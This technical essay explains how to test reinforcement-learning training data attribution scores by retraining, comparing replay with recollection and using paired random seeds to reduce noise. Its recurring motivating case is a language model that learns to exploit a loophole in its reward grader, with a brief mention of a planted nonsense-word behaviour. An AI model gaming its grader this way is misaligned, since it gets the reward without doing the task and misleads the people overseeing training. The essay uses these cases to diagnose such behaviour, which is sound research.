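# Checking Reinforcement Learning Attribution Scores by Retraining with Shared Random Seeds

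## Attribution scores, retraining and random seeds

Training data attribution is the study of how individual pieces of training data affect the trained model. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task and the rewards it receives, these pieces are usually episodes: one game, one run of a simulated robot, or one response to a prompt. An attribution score estimates how much an episode contributed. The direct way to check a score is to remove the episode, retrain and compare the two models. But training twice with identical data and settings also produces two different models, and the difference between them can be much larger than the effect of any single episode.

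### One round of training

The model being trained is the policy, which assigns probabilities to actions or, for a language model, to next tokens (the word fragments that make up its text). Online reinforcement learning trains the policy in rounds, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides each round into two phases. First, the current policy generates a batch of episodes, and the training program saves a record of each step with the state, the action, the reward, the probability the policy gave that action, and an estimate of how well the action turned out. Then the program draws small groups of records (minibatches) and adjusts the policy's weights on one group after another. The adjusted policy generates the next batch.

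These adjustments depend on an estimate called the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected. Suppose a policy normally collects another 5 points from a certain position, but collects 7 after one particular move. That move has an advantage of +2, so the update makes it more probable. A move that led to 4 points would have an advantage of −1 and become less probable. The expectation is also an estimate, and a bad one harms learning. In FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, Hu and colleagues found that many of the records most harmful to learning had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, judged against an average over many simulated continuations.

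Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two algorithms that recur in the attribution literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to take several passes over the same batch without ruining the policy. For each record, PPO divides the action's new probability by its probability at the time of collection, multiplies that ratio by the advantage and adjusts the policy to increase the product. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the direction that increases the product (0.8 or 1.2 in the paper's best-scoring setting), moving it further no longer improves the objective. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the expected return used to calculate the advantage. One variant replaces the limit with a penalty for moving away from the old policy.

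Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. If one response in a group of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is about +1.7 and theirs about −0.6. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Since the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group, GRPO often uses many responses per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The DeepSeekMath training used 64.

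### What an attribution score means

A language model trained against an automatic grader sometimes learns to get the reward without doing the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Once the model began exploiting a loophole in the reward during a GRPO run, a detection score rose sharply and the reward rose with it. An engineer who finds such a model will want to know which training episodes led it to exploit the grader.

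Attribution requires a target, meaning some measurement of the final policy, such as the share of held-out tasks on which the policy exploits the grader. A score of +0.02 for an episode would then mean that the episode raised this share by two percentage points. Training once with all the data (the baseline run) and once without the episode (the deletion run) tests this prediction. The share should be two percentage points lower after the deletion run, so the leave-one-out effect, defined as the target after the deletion run minus the target after the baseline run, should be −0.02. Many practical scores are not in the target's units, however, and predict only which deletions matter more than others.

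The simpler kind of estimator works with gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast some quantity changes as that weight changes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, an estimator of this kind, for supervised learning. For each update that used a given example, TracIn takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the target's gradient (multiply entry by entry, then add) and scales it by the step size. It then sums the results over the updates. A large total means that training on the example pushed the weights in a direction that also moved the target. Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to score PPO records within a single round. When they filtered out records with negative scores before updating, training needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match the standard results, so the scores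 do contain some useful information. Hu and colleagues also concede that the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, partly because of TracIn itself but mainly because causal effects are hard to track when the data and the policy keep affecting each other. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), TracIn treats the training set as fixed and follows the model's weights over time, whereas the methods covered earlier in the survey define influence by changes to the training set.

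*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the small shift in the weights that follows from removing one record at one update. It then carries that shift through the later updates, using the curvature of the training loss to calculate how each update shrinks, stretches or turns it, and compares the final shift with the target's gradient. A second term estimates how the shifted policy would have collected different data; a variant, RL-IF-opt, omits this term to reduce computation. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the paper shows two records that look harmful over a short horizon but turn out beneficial over a longer one. RL-IF is an approximation that works best for small shifts. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but several of the paper's experiments use the adaptive optimiser Adam.

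### Why retraining is the reference test

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes attribution methods as attempts to approximate the causal effect of training data on a model's behaviour after training. Retraining produces that effect without assuming that the shift is small, and it uses the same optimiser as the real training. Hu and colleagues reject retraining as a way of computing scores because it is too computationally expensive. That is fair when a buffer holds thousands of records, but checking only a sample of scores requires less computation.

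In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", both nonsense words. Ten supervised examples introduced the link, and GRPO then strengthened it with a bonus reward on some of the episodes (or "rollouts") that contained the answer. Retraining without the boosted episodes lowered the share of 20 test prompts showing the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Retraining without an equally large random set of other episodes left the share unchanged on all three. The runs predate Nautiyal's integrity checks, and on one seed the behaviour still appeared in about 65% of the test prompts after retraining without the boosted episodes, because the supervised examples had already taught it. Even so, the difference between the two deletions is hard to explain unless the boosted episodes were a cause of the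 behaviour.

Pruthi and colleagues object to using deletion as a standard for attribution scores. If a training set contains near copies of an example, removing one will probably change nothing, even if the copies matter a great deal together. The objection is especially strong in reinforcement learning, because a policy that has found an exploit is likely to produce it many times in one round. But it applies to deleting examples one at a time, and Nautiyal saw a clear effect after removing the boosted episodes as a group. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the usual summary of how well attribution scores predict retraining results, also relies on deleting groups.

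### Where the randomness comes from

A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed yields the same sequence of draws. An online run uses these draws at many points. Runs that differ only in their random numbers end with different policies, and the resulting spread in the target is called seed noise.

| Source | What differs between runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The starting policy, or the trainable parts that fine-tuning adds to an existing model |
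| Prompt order | Which prompts the policy answers, and how early in training |
| Environment | Starting positions, chance events and, on real robots, sensor delays |
| Action or token sampling | The move or token that the policy draws from its own probabilities |
| Minibatch order | Which records share an update, and which come first |
| Dropout | Which units the training program switches off at each update |
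| Random grader | The reward for one and the same response |
| Hardware arithmetic | The last digits of long sums |

Much of this list predates language models. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the environment, the policy's random choices and minibatch sampling. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) includes initial weights and the sensor delays of physical robots.

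Few training runs contain every source of randomness. In *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, three GRPO runs started from byte-identical weights. The seed controlled the choice of 8,000 prompts, their order and the sampling of responses. Accuracy still varied by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Starting from an existing model does not always remove the randomness in initial weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set both the data order and the starting values of LoRA matrices, which are small trainable additions to a larger model. That paper compares repeating a run to measuring an object twice to find out how precise the ruler is. Dropout is also a source only in some set-ups. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a rate of 5% in their language-model run.

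Seeding alone does not control variation from hardware arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how these differences slightly shift a language model's scores for the next token, which can change the top-scoring token and then the rest of the response. A server can return two different answers to one prompt merely because it processed the prompt alongside different requests. If the grader is a language model, the same mechanism could make it pass a response in one run and fail an identical response in the next. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports that its training runs used fixed seeds but did not enforce deterministic graphics-processor routines, and warns that a rerun on another system may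 not reproduce the weights bit for bit. Deterministic routines exist but run somewhat slower.

### Why one episode is hard to isolate

In online reinforcement learning, deleting one example also changes the data that come later, whereas in a fixed dataset the other examples stay the same. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, illustrates this with a learner that chooses twice between two slot machines. Suppose the learner first chooses either machine with probability 0.5, tries the first one and wins. Under Rege's update rule with a learning rate of 0.5, the probability of choosing that machine again rises to about 0.73; without the update it stays at 0.5. The second choice is also training data, so deleting the first update changes the distribution of later data. An experimenter has to decide whether the deletion run reuses the later data recorded in the baseline run (replay)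 or lets the changed policy generate its own (recollection). In a real run this effect recurs every round, so deleting an early grader exploit could remove many later ones too.

The other difficulty is that the effect of one record is small. Liu and colleagues report that removing a single record often changes the final policy's behaviour only negligibly, while chance events in the environment make retraining runs vary substantially. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings but different seeds showed the planted behaviour in 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Each run used about 16,000 episodes. With only 20 test prompts, the target can change only in steps of five percentage points, and removing one episode in 16,000 is unlikely to cause a change that large.

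Variation between seeds can also hide the effect of larger deletions. Vary and colleagues retrained an image classifier on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and estimated that seeds contributed 3.43 times as much variance to the output as the choice of subset did. For two language tasks, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39. These are supervised models, but in reinforcement learning, too, the variation between seeds depends on what is measured. In the GRPO runs of *QLPO* (2026), a paper on shortening model responses, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three seeds. Its average response length varied far more relative to its mean, with a standard deviation of 1,076 around a mean of 9,256.

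Even the steadier of those targets would be impractical to measure by comparing independent runs. Suppose deleting an episode shifts accuracy by 0.01 points, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and it would take roughly 20,000 pairs of runs for the average effect to be two standard errors from zero. Using common random numbers means giving the baseline run and the deletion run the same random draws, so that the noise they share cancels in their difference.

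## What to delete and what to hold fixed

"Retrain without this episode" leaves several decisions open. The episode may have supplied hundreds of records, affected the average against which GRPO judged other responses, and changed the policy that generated every later batch. Two experimenters could follow the instruction, handle these links differently and report different effects, even without seed noise. According to Rege, a full specification of an attribution method must state its unit, its treatment of later data and its target. How the item is removed from the update belongs on that list too, because in GRPO it can determine whether the other responses to the same prompt still contribute to training.

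### Choosing the unit

The smallest unit to delete is a single use of a single record, since PPO uses each record several times. In Liu and colleagues' runs with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO used each record once in each of 20 passes. Their formal definition of the leave-one-out effect removes the record from only one minibatch and leaves the other 19 uses in place. This keeps the mathematics simple, because the deletion directly changes only one update. Testing whether the record should have been in the batch at all requires removing every use, and Hu and colleagues accordingly score a record by adding up its contributions to all the updates of the round.

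Records are useful for finding faults inside an episode, such as one move with a badly wrong advantage estimate. For language models, a record would be a single token, which is usually too small a unit. Hu and colleagues switch to whole prompt-response pairs when they move from games to a language model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which filters the data that PPO uses to train language models, also works with whole episodes. Episodes also suit questions about grader exploits, because the grader rewards the whole response.

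The deleted unit can also be larger than an episode, either all the responses to one prompt in one round or the entire batch. Deleting all the responses to a prompt shows whether training on that prompt in that round mattered. Deleting a batch usually has a bigger, more easily measured effect, but it cannot show which episode was responsible. The attribution scores also have to be as fine-grained as the deletion. Nautiyal points out that methods that store one gradient per update give every episode in that update the same score, so they can identify influential updates but cannot rank the episodes within them.

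### Removing the item from the update

The simplest way to delete an item is to multiply its contribution to the gradient by zero. In Rege's formal model, every interaction has a weight of 1, and deletion changes one weight to 0. The learner still observes the interaction but does not learn from it. Liu and colleagues do the same with a record in a minibatch of *b* records, and still divide the summed gradient by *b*.

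A program that filters the data before training would normally divide by *b* − 1 instead of *b*, which changes what the experiment measures. Let *g* be the deleted record's gradient and *ḡ* the average gradient of its minibatch. With the original divisor, deletion changes the average by −*g*/*b*, so the experiment measures the record's own effect on the weights. With the new divisor, deletion changes the average by (*ḡ* − *g*)/(*b* − 1), so the experiment measures how the record differs from the rest of its minibatch, and a record whose gradient equals the average has no effect. Gradient methods such as TracIn estimate the record's own effect, so a fair test of them keeps the original divisor. An engineer who plans to filter data and then train normally should renormalise by dividing by *b* − 1, to match what the training program will do. Renormalising raises the weight of the remaining records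 by only 1.6% in a minibatch of 64, but by a third when a group of four loses one response.

An experimenter can also replace a response with a new one, sampled for the same prompt from the policy that generated the batch. This keeps the batch and group sizes fixed, but it compares the original response with a typical one from that policy. If 70% of the policy's responses already exploited the grader, the replacement would probably do so too, and the measured effect could be small even if exploits were driving the training. The new response also adds randomness, so the experimenter would have to average over several replacements.

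#### How one GRPO response affects its siblings

Since GRPO compares each response with its group, deleting one can change the advantages of the others (its siblings). Take again a group of four in which response A gets a reward of 1, while B, C and D get 0. The program can keep the siblings' original advantages or recalculate them from the three rewards that remain:

| Deletion | A | B | C | D |
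|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| A, advantages kept | – | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| A, advantages recalculated | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, advantages kept | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | – |
| D, advantages recalculated | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | – |

Without A, the three remaining responses all have the same reward. If the program recalculates the advantages, these responses stop contributing to the update. If it keeps the old advantages, training still makes all three less probable, only because they scored lower than the deleted response. The problem remains in larger groups. With one success among 64 responses, each failure has an advantage of only −0.13, but the 63 failures add up to −7.9, which matches the successful response's +7.9 in magnitude.

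Keeping the other responses' advantages fixed when deleting a response isolates that response's own gradient. This fits Rege's convention that the learner has observed the item, and it is the right rule for testing a score based on that gradient. Recalculating the advantages shows what would have happened if the policy had never written the response. This is usually more relevant to explaining how a model learned to exploit its grader, because a successful exploit also lowers the advantages of the honest responses in its group.

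Nautiyal trained with groups of four and does not say whether the leave-out runs recalculated the siblings' advantages, so the drops in the planted behaviour may include some sibling effects. Since the bonus reward was the suspected cause, it would also have made sense to use a third rule, which keeps the boosted response but removes its bonus. In the example, changing A's reward to 0 makes all four advantages zero. That group would contribute nothing in Nautiyal's set-up, but in a GRPO run with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the penalty would still apply to it.

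PPO has a milder version of the same difficulty. It usually calculates a record's advantage from the rewards and critic estimates at later steps of the same episode, so removing one record from the update leaves its reward in its neighbours' advantages. Removing that reward too would produce advantages for an episode that never took place, so it makes sense to keep the advantages fixed when removing single records. Whole episodes are easier to remove, except in programs that rescale advantages across a minibatch. The experimenter also has to consider the critic, which trained on the same episode and affects the advantages of later rounds.

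#### Optimiser state and number of steps

Adam, the optimiser in many of these experiments, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. A deletion run should start with the baseline run's averages at the point of deletion and update them without the deleted item. If the deletion removes every item in an update, the experimenter must choose between applying the update with a zero gradient and skipping it. The two differ because Adam's running average of past gradients still moves the weights when the current gradient is zero. Skipping the update also puts any learning-rate schedule that counts steps one step behind, unless the program advances the counter anyway.

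Large deletions can shorten training too. A batch of 2,048 records, split into minibatches of 64 and used for ten passes, produces 320 updates. If the experimenter removes a quarter of the records and repacks the rest into full minibatches, only 240 updates remain. The policy could then be worse just because it trained for fewer updates. Setting the deleted records' weights to zero inside the original minibatches keeps the number at 320. The experimenter can also compare the deletion with a random deletion of equal size, as Nautiyal did, so that both runs lose the same number of updates.

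### Replay and recollection

After removing the item from the update, the experimenter must either replay the recorded later data or let the changed policy collect its own. Both options keep the history up to and including the deleted item. Rege defines the recollection effect (which the paper calls conditional intervention) as an average over all the ways the later data could turn out, minus the same average for the unchanged learner. A single recollection run provides one sample toward the first average.

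Rege splits the recollection effect into two parts:

recollection effect = average replay effect + sum over possible later data of (change in their probability × target after training on them)

The theorem concerns a very small reduction in the item's weight. For a full deletion, the same split holds exactly if the second part uses the changed learner's targets. Suppose the deleted episode is an early grader exploit. In the baseline run, later batches have a 60% chance of being full of exploits, in which case the final policy exploits the grader on 50% of tasks. Otherwise the final rate is 10%. After the deletion, training on the same exploit-filled batches would lead to a rate of 40%, and training on the other batches would still lead to 10%. The average replay effect is therefore 0.6 × (−10), or −6 percentage points. But the deletion also lowers the chance of exploit-filled batches from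 60% to 30%, which adds 0.3 × (10 − 40), or −9 points. The recollection effect is the total, −15 points, and the replay effect is less than half of it.

Published definitions differ on this point. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines replay-LOO, a leave-one-out effect measured with the batches of later episodes held fixed. Rege classes replay-LOO as replay even though it follows an effect across several rounds. The newer RL-LOO of Liu and colleagues removes one use of a record and includes "the induced changes in future sampling", so it belongs with recollection. Confusingly, they also write of "replaying" the rest of the optimisation.

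| Definition or test | What it removes | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' filtering test | All records with negative scores in one round | None, since it stops after that round | Average return in new test episodes |
| Replay-LOO | One record | As recorded | A measure based on episodes from a later, better policy |
| RL-LOO | One use of a record in one minibatch | Generated by the changed policy | Surrogate return on fixed episodes |
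| Rege's recollection effect | One interaction | Generated by the changed policy, averaged over outcomes | Any measurement of the final learner |

You can't tell from a definition how the researchers who proposed it ran their tests. Liu and colleagues generated new episodes when they measured leave-one-out effects in FrozenLake, but held the episodes fixed in another comparison over one to five rounds. Because the episodes were fixed in the second experiment, a correlation from it is evidence only about replay effects.

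#### A reversal of sign

Replay can also get the direction wrong. Rege proves this with the two-choice slot-machine learner, using different numbers. At first it chooses machine 1 with probability 1/4. It tries machine 1, wins, and updates with a learning rate of (log 3)/4, about 0.27, which raises the probability to exactly 1/2. The update rule divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, so a win on an unlikely machine has a larger effect. Machine 1 always pays. The proof needs machine 2 to pay almost always and the second learning rate to exceed 1. With a 99% chance of payment and a learning rate of 1.5, Rege's update rule gives these final probabilities of choosing machine 1:

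| Second choice and result | Chance in baseline run | Chance after deletion | Final probability, baseline | Final probability, first update deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 pays | 50% | 25% | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Machine 2 pays | 49.5% | 74.25% | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Machine 2 does not pay | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Replay compares the last two columns, weighting the rows by their baseline probabilities. The average rises from 0.502 to 0.519, so deleting the first win seems to make the learner slightly more likely to choose machine 1. The rise comes from the first row, where the changed learner gives machine 1 a low probability, so the second win causes a larger update. Recollection weights the rows by the changed learner's own probabilities. That learner picks machine 1 only a quarter of the time, and its average final probability is 0.282. The real effect of the deletion is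 therefore −0.22, while the replay effect is +0.017.

In the main text, Rege explains the reversal by saying that a losing choice pushes the learner towards the better machine. This explanation cannot be right, because a losing choice earns a reward of zero, which changes nothing under the paper's update rule. The proof in the appendix uses a first-round win instead, and it holds.

#### When recorded data are enough

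Rege shows that better records cannot in general repair replay, even if an experimenter knows how likely every possible course of the later data was in the baseline run and how the changed learner would respond to each one.

The proof uses a family of two-round environments. After the first round, the learner's only parameter is 0 in the baseline run and −1 if the first update is deleted. The second round produces a 1 with probability σ(*γ* × parameter) and otherwise a 0, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *γ* is a property of the environment. The target is the second outcome. In the baseline run the parameter is 0, so the probability of a 1 is 1/2 for every *γ*. Replay keeps the outcome fixed, so it always finds an effect of zero. But deleting the first update lowers the probability of a 1 to 0.12 when *γ* is 2 and raises it to 0.88 when *γ*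 is −2. Baseline data contain no information about *γ*, because the learner never reaches a parameter value at which *γ* affects the outcome.

An experimenter can calculate the recollection effect from baseline data when the learner influences later data only through its actions. The environment may react to those actions and to the rest of the visible history, but it must not depend on the learner's weights in any other way. For each later action in a baseline run, the experimenter divides its probability under the changed policy by its probability under the baseline policy, then multiplies these ratios together. The product is the factor by which the changed policy makes that run's later data more or less likely. Averaging the changed learner's results over baseline runs, weighted by these products, gives the recollection effect. This also requires a known update rule, a target that can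 be calculated from baseline data, and a baseline policy that gives some probability to everything the changed policy might do.

Many GRPO runs come close to meeting these conditions because the prompts come from a fixed list, the program can calculate the probability of every token, and the grader stays the same. A run whose grader shares weights with the policy would not meet them if nobody knew how the grader's judgements changed with those weights.

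However, "logged data suffice" here assumes that we know the full distribution of baseline runs. One log records a single course of events, and estimating the average requires many continuations from the same point. The weights can also become useless in long runs. If the changed policy is 1% more likely to choose each of a continuation's 1,000 tokens, its weight is about 21,000, so a few continuations would dominate the average. The method looks practical for short horizons, where the same baseline continuations could be reused for many candidate deletions. For a full language-model run, generating new episodes is safer.

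RL-IF includes a rougher version of this correction. Its sampling term uses only the probability of the action in each record and leaves out how earlier actions changed the chance of reaching the state in that record.

#### Small steps and short horizons

The slot-machine reversal depended on large updates. Rege proves that for this kind of learner, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The effect of one update shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so for a fixed number of rounds, replay becomes accurate as the learning rate falls.

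The number of rounds matters just as much as the learning rate. With a constant learning rate *η*, *R* later rounds and choice probabilities between *c* and 1 − *c*, the gap in the final choice probability is at most *R*²*η*²/(16*c*³). For *η* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.1, this limit is about 0.006 after ten rounds and 0.6 after a hundred, though the actual gap may be far smaller. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of rounds leaves the limit unchanged, so a small learning rate alone does not guarantee that replay is accurate.

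Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the sampling term varies by task. Including it made almost no difference to RL-IF's scores for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, but improved the scores' average agreement with retraining in FrozenLake. The authors relate this partly to the learning rate, which was 50 times higher in FrozenLake. That comparison is weak because FrozenLake used plain gradient descent while the robots used Adam, and the same learning rate has different effects under the two methods. The authors also found that the training loss was much less curved in FrozenLake, which may be the more important difference.

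Rege defines a compromise between replay and full recollection that lets the deletion influence data collection for only *L* rounds. Setting *L* = 0 gives the average replay effect, and setting *L* to the number of remaining rounds gives the full recollection effect. After round *L*, the changed learner keeps learning, but its data come from the policy that an unchanged learner would have had after seeing the same history. An exact version of the test therefore needs a second learner, which trains on the same data with the deleted item at full weight and takes over data collection after round *L*. Switching back to the old recorded batches would be easier, but those batches belong to a different history.

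The error of this compromise is the sum of the contributions from the omitted rounds. A round contributes a lot if the deletion still affects the weights by that round, the weights strongly affect the data, and different data lead to very different targets. If an experimenter can bound these three effects, Rege's formula gives the smallest *L* that keeps the error below a chosen tolerance. Nobody has such bounds for a large language model, so in practice the experimenter increases *L* and checks whether the result still changes.

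#### Which one to use

Replay is the correct test for an estimator that treats later data as fixed. If such an estimator disagrees with a recollection test, the cause could be a poor estimate of the replay effect or a large shift in the data. Replay is also the right choice when the engineer will reuse the recorded episodes. Liu and colleagues do this in RINSE, a filtering method that trains for a few rounds, removes the records with the most harmful scores and trains again on the rest.

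Reusing recorded episodes is a complication because PPO is designed for data from the current policy, and after a deletion the episodes come from a slightly different policy. The probability ratios no longer start at 1, and some may already be outside PPO's clipping range before the first update. RINSE's second pass uses a modified objective that penalizes moving away from the policies along the retraining path. In a test of attribution scores, the baseline run would need the same modification. The recorded advantages also come from the baseline critic, so an experimenter must decide whether to keep them or recalculate them with the changed critic.

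Answering questions about causes requires collecting the training data again after the deletion. If an early exploit led to hundreds of later ones, a deletion run that still trains on those later exploits removes very little of the early exploit's effect.

### Starting from a checkpoint

Deleting an interaction, or reducing its weight, cannot change anything that happened before it, because the learner updates on an interaction only after observing it. Rege calls this prefix invariance. The deletion run can therefore save computation by loading the baseline checkpoint from just before the first update that used the deleted item. For an episode, this checkpoint is the policy at the start of the round, together with the batch it has already generated. Hu and colleagues did this in their filtering test, retraining from the start of each round on the filtered batch. For a group of episodes spread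 over many rounds, the deletion run starts from the round with the earliest episode.

An episode from online training exists only in the run that produced it, so a new run with another seed won't contain the episode to be deleted. An experimenter can therefore repeat a deletion test over seeds in one of two ways. They can keep the history fixed and vary only the random numbers after the checkpoint, which measures the effect of this particular episode. Or they can vary the whole run and use a deletion rule that applies in every run, such as "remove all boosted episodes" or "remove the third episode of round 10". Rege calls the average effect of the episode in a fixed position a slot-level influence. It describes a typical episode in that position and may differ greatly from the effect of the episode the engineer is investigating.

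The checkpoint for a deletion run must contain the policy's weights, the critic, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators, and the current batch with its recorded probabilities and advantages. If the program scales observations or rewards by running statistics, the checkpoint must contain those too. A good test of the checkpoint is to restart from it without deleting anything and see whether the result matches the baseline run.

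A restart can also go wrong unnoticed. One of Nautiyal's runs resumed an earlier, interrupted attempt from the middle of training. This mixed the two runs' checkpoints and their lists of episodes that received the bonus, but the run still passed a simple check that training had taken place. Nautiyal found the error by comparing the total number of episodes with the number the settings should have produced, and excluded the run.

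### Choosing the target

Hu and colleagues calculate scores with a surrogate instead of the obvious target, a policy's average return. They avoid average return because it varies a lot from episode to episode, and because a changed policy visits different states, so there is no fixed test set as in supervised learning. They calculate the surrogate on recorded episodes from a reference policy. For every recorded action, they multiply the logarithm of its probability under the policy being tested by its advantage under the reference policy, then average the results. The surrogate rises when the policy makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so.

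Near the reference policy, the surrogate follows the return closely. Liu and colleagues prove that if the advantages are exact and the deletion moves the weights only slightly, the changes in the surrogate and the return agree up to an error proportional to the square of the movement. The two can differ much more when the policy changes a lot. Suppose a policy makes a single decision, action *a* earns 1, action *b* earns −1, and the reference policy chooses each half of the time. If a deletion raises the probability of *a* from 0.5 to 0.55, both the return and the surrogate increase by 0.10. If it raises the probability to 0.99, the return increases by 0.98 and the surrogate by 2.3, because the return cannot exceed 1 while the logarithms in the surrogate are unbounded.

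The choice of reference policy therefore matters. Hu and colleagues use the policy from the start of the round, which lets them reuse the training batch as the test set. Liu and colleagues look several rounds ahead and use the final policy with new episodes generated by it. In their filtering experiments on Ant and HalfCheetah, this worked better than using the initial policy with its own episodes or the final policy with episodes from the whole period. They also reverse the sign, so a negative leave-one-out effect means the deletion improved the policy.

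Fixed episodes remove one source of noise, since both policies face the same states and actions. But they can miss effects that collecting new episodes is meant to measure. If the changed policy finds an exploit that appears in none of the reference episodes, the surrogate will not reflect it. Errors in the advantage estimates also carry over to the surrogate. Hu and colleagues argue that these errors mostly average out, and their filtering test gives this some support. They chose the records with the surrogate, and the retrained policies consistently earned higher returns in new test episodes.

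It is best to check an estimator against the quantity it predicts, which for RL-IF and the method of Hu and colleagues is the surrogate. To test a claim that an episode improved the policy or taught it to exploit the grader, the experimenter should run both final policies and measure the return or the rate of exploits. Measuring the surrogate as well takes little extra work once the retraining is complete, and it helps locate a failure. If a score predicts the surrogate but not the return, the problem is probably the surrogate.

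But the direct measurement needs many test episodes. Liu and colleagues evaluated each policy on 32 episodes in three of their robot tasks, on 100 in BipedalWalker, where episodes are longer, and on 1,000 in LunarLander and FrozenLake, which take little compute to run. If the baseline and deletion policies each exploit the grader on about half of 1,000 independent test tasks, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from the testing alone. That error would hide the effect of most single training episodes.

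## Pairing runs to measure the effect of one episode

Extra test episodes reduce the testing error but not the seed noise. To detect the effect of one episode, the experimenter can average over many runs or pair each baseline run with a deletion run that uses the same random numbers. The variance of the difference between two runs shows how much each option reduces this noise.

### The variance of a paired difference

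Let *Y*₀ be the target after a baseline run and *Y*₁ the target after a deletion run. Removing one episode barely changes how widely the target varies between seeds, so both have roughly the same variance, σ². This includes the testing error, part of which also cancels if both policies face the same test tasks. The variance of the difference is

Var(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀) = 2σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

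where ρ is the correlation between the two runs of a pair. Independent seeds make ρ zero. If the experimenter averages the difference over *n* pairs, each with a new seed, the variance of that average is

- 2σ²/*n* with independent seeds
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n* with shared seeds

In the simplest case, ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from sources both runs share. If the random prompt order accounts for 90% of σ² and affects both runs equally, ρ is 0.9, and the difference between the runs has only 10% of the variance it would have if they were independent.

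Pairing does not change the expected difference. Each run in a pair is still an ordinary run with a random seed, so its average target does not depend on which seed the other run used. Pairing reduces noise only if ρ is positive, and a negative ρ makes the difference noisier than it would be with independent runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) proves the identity without assuming equal variances. The technique is well understood in ordinary simulation, as Sharma notes, but there a seed usually fixes single random draws rather than a whole course of training.

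The experimenter must also analyse the runs as pairs, by calculating the difference for each seed and then the spread of those differences. A test for two independent groups assumes the paired runs are uncorrelated, so its standard error would be too large.

### How many pairs a test needs

A test at the 5% level detects an effect when the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

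*n* ≈ 15.7σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

Suppose a policy's return varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and deleting one episode changes it by 0.5 points on average. The number of pairs then depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of one difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17.3 | 9,400 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 6,300 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 630 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 63 |

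Each pair consists of two runs, so a test with independent seeds would take about 12,600 runs to measure the effect of one episode. A moderate correlation between the paired runs does not help much, since raising it from 0 to 0.5 only halves the number of runs needed. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 divides that number by ten.

Deleting more episodes at once reduces the number of pairs needed, *n*, even faster, because *n* is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If twenty episodes have effects that add up to 10 points, the experimenter needs only about 16 pairs to detect their joint effect, even at ρ = 0. A *t*-test, which accounts for σ being an estimate, would need one or two more. Most tests of attribution scores delete groups for this reason.

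ρ is unknown before any runs, so the experimenter would normally start with a pilot. If *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences in the pilot, the formula becomes *n* ≈ 7.85*s*²/δ². With ten pilot pairs, the true variance could easily be half or three times *s*².

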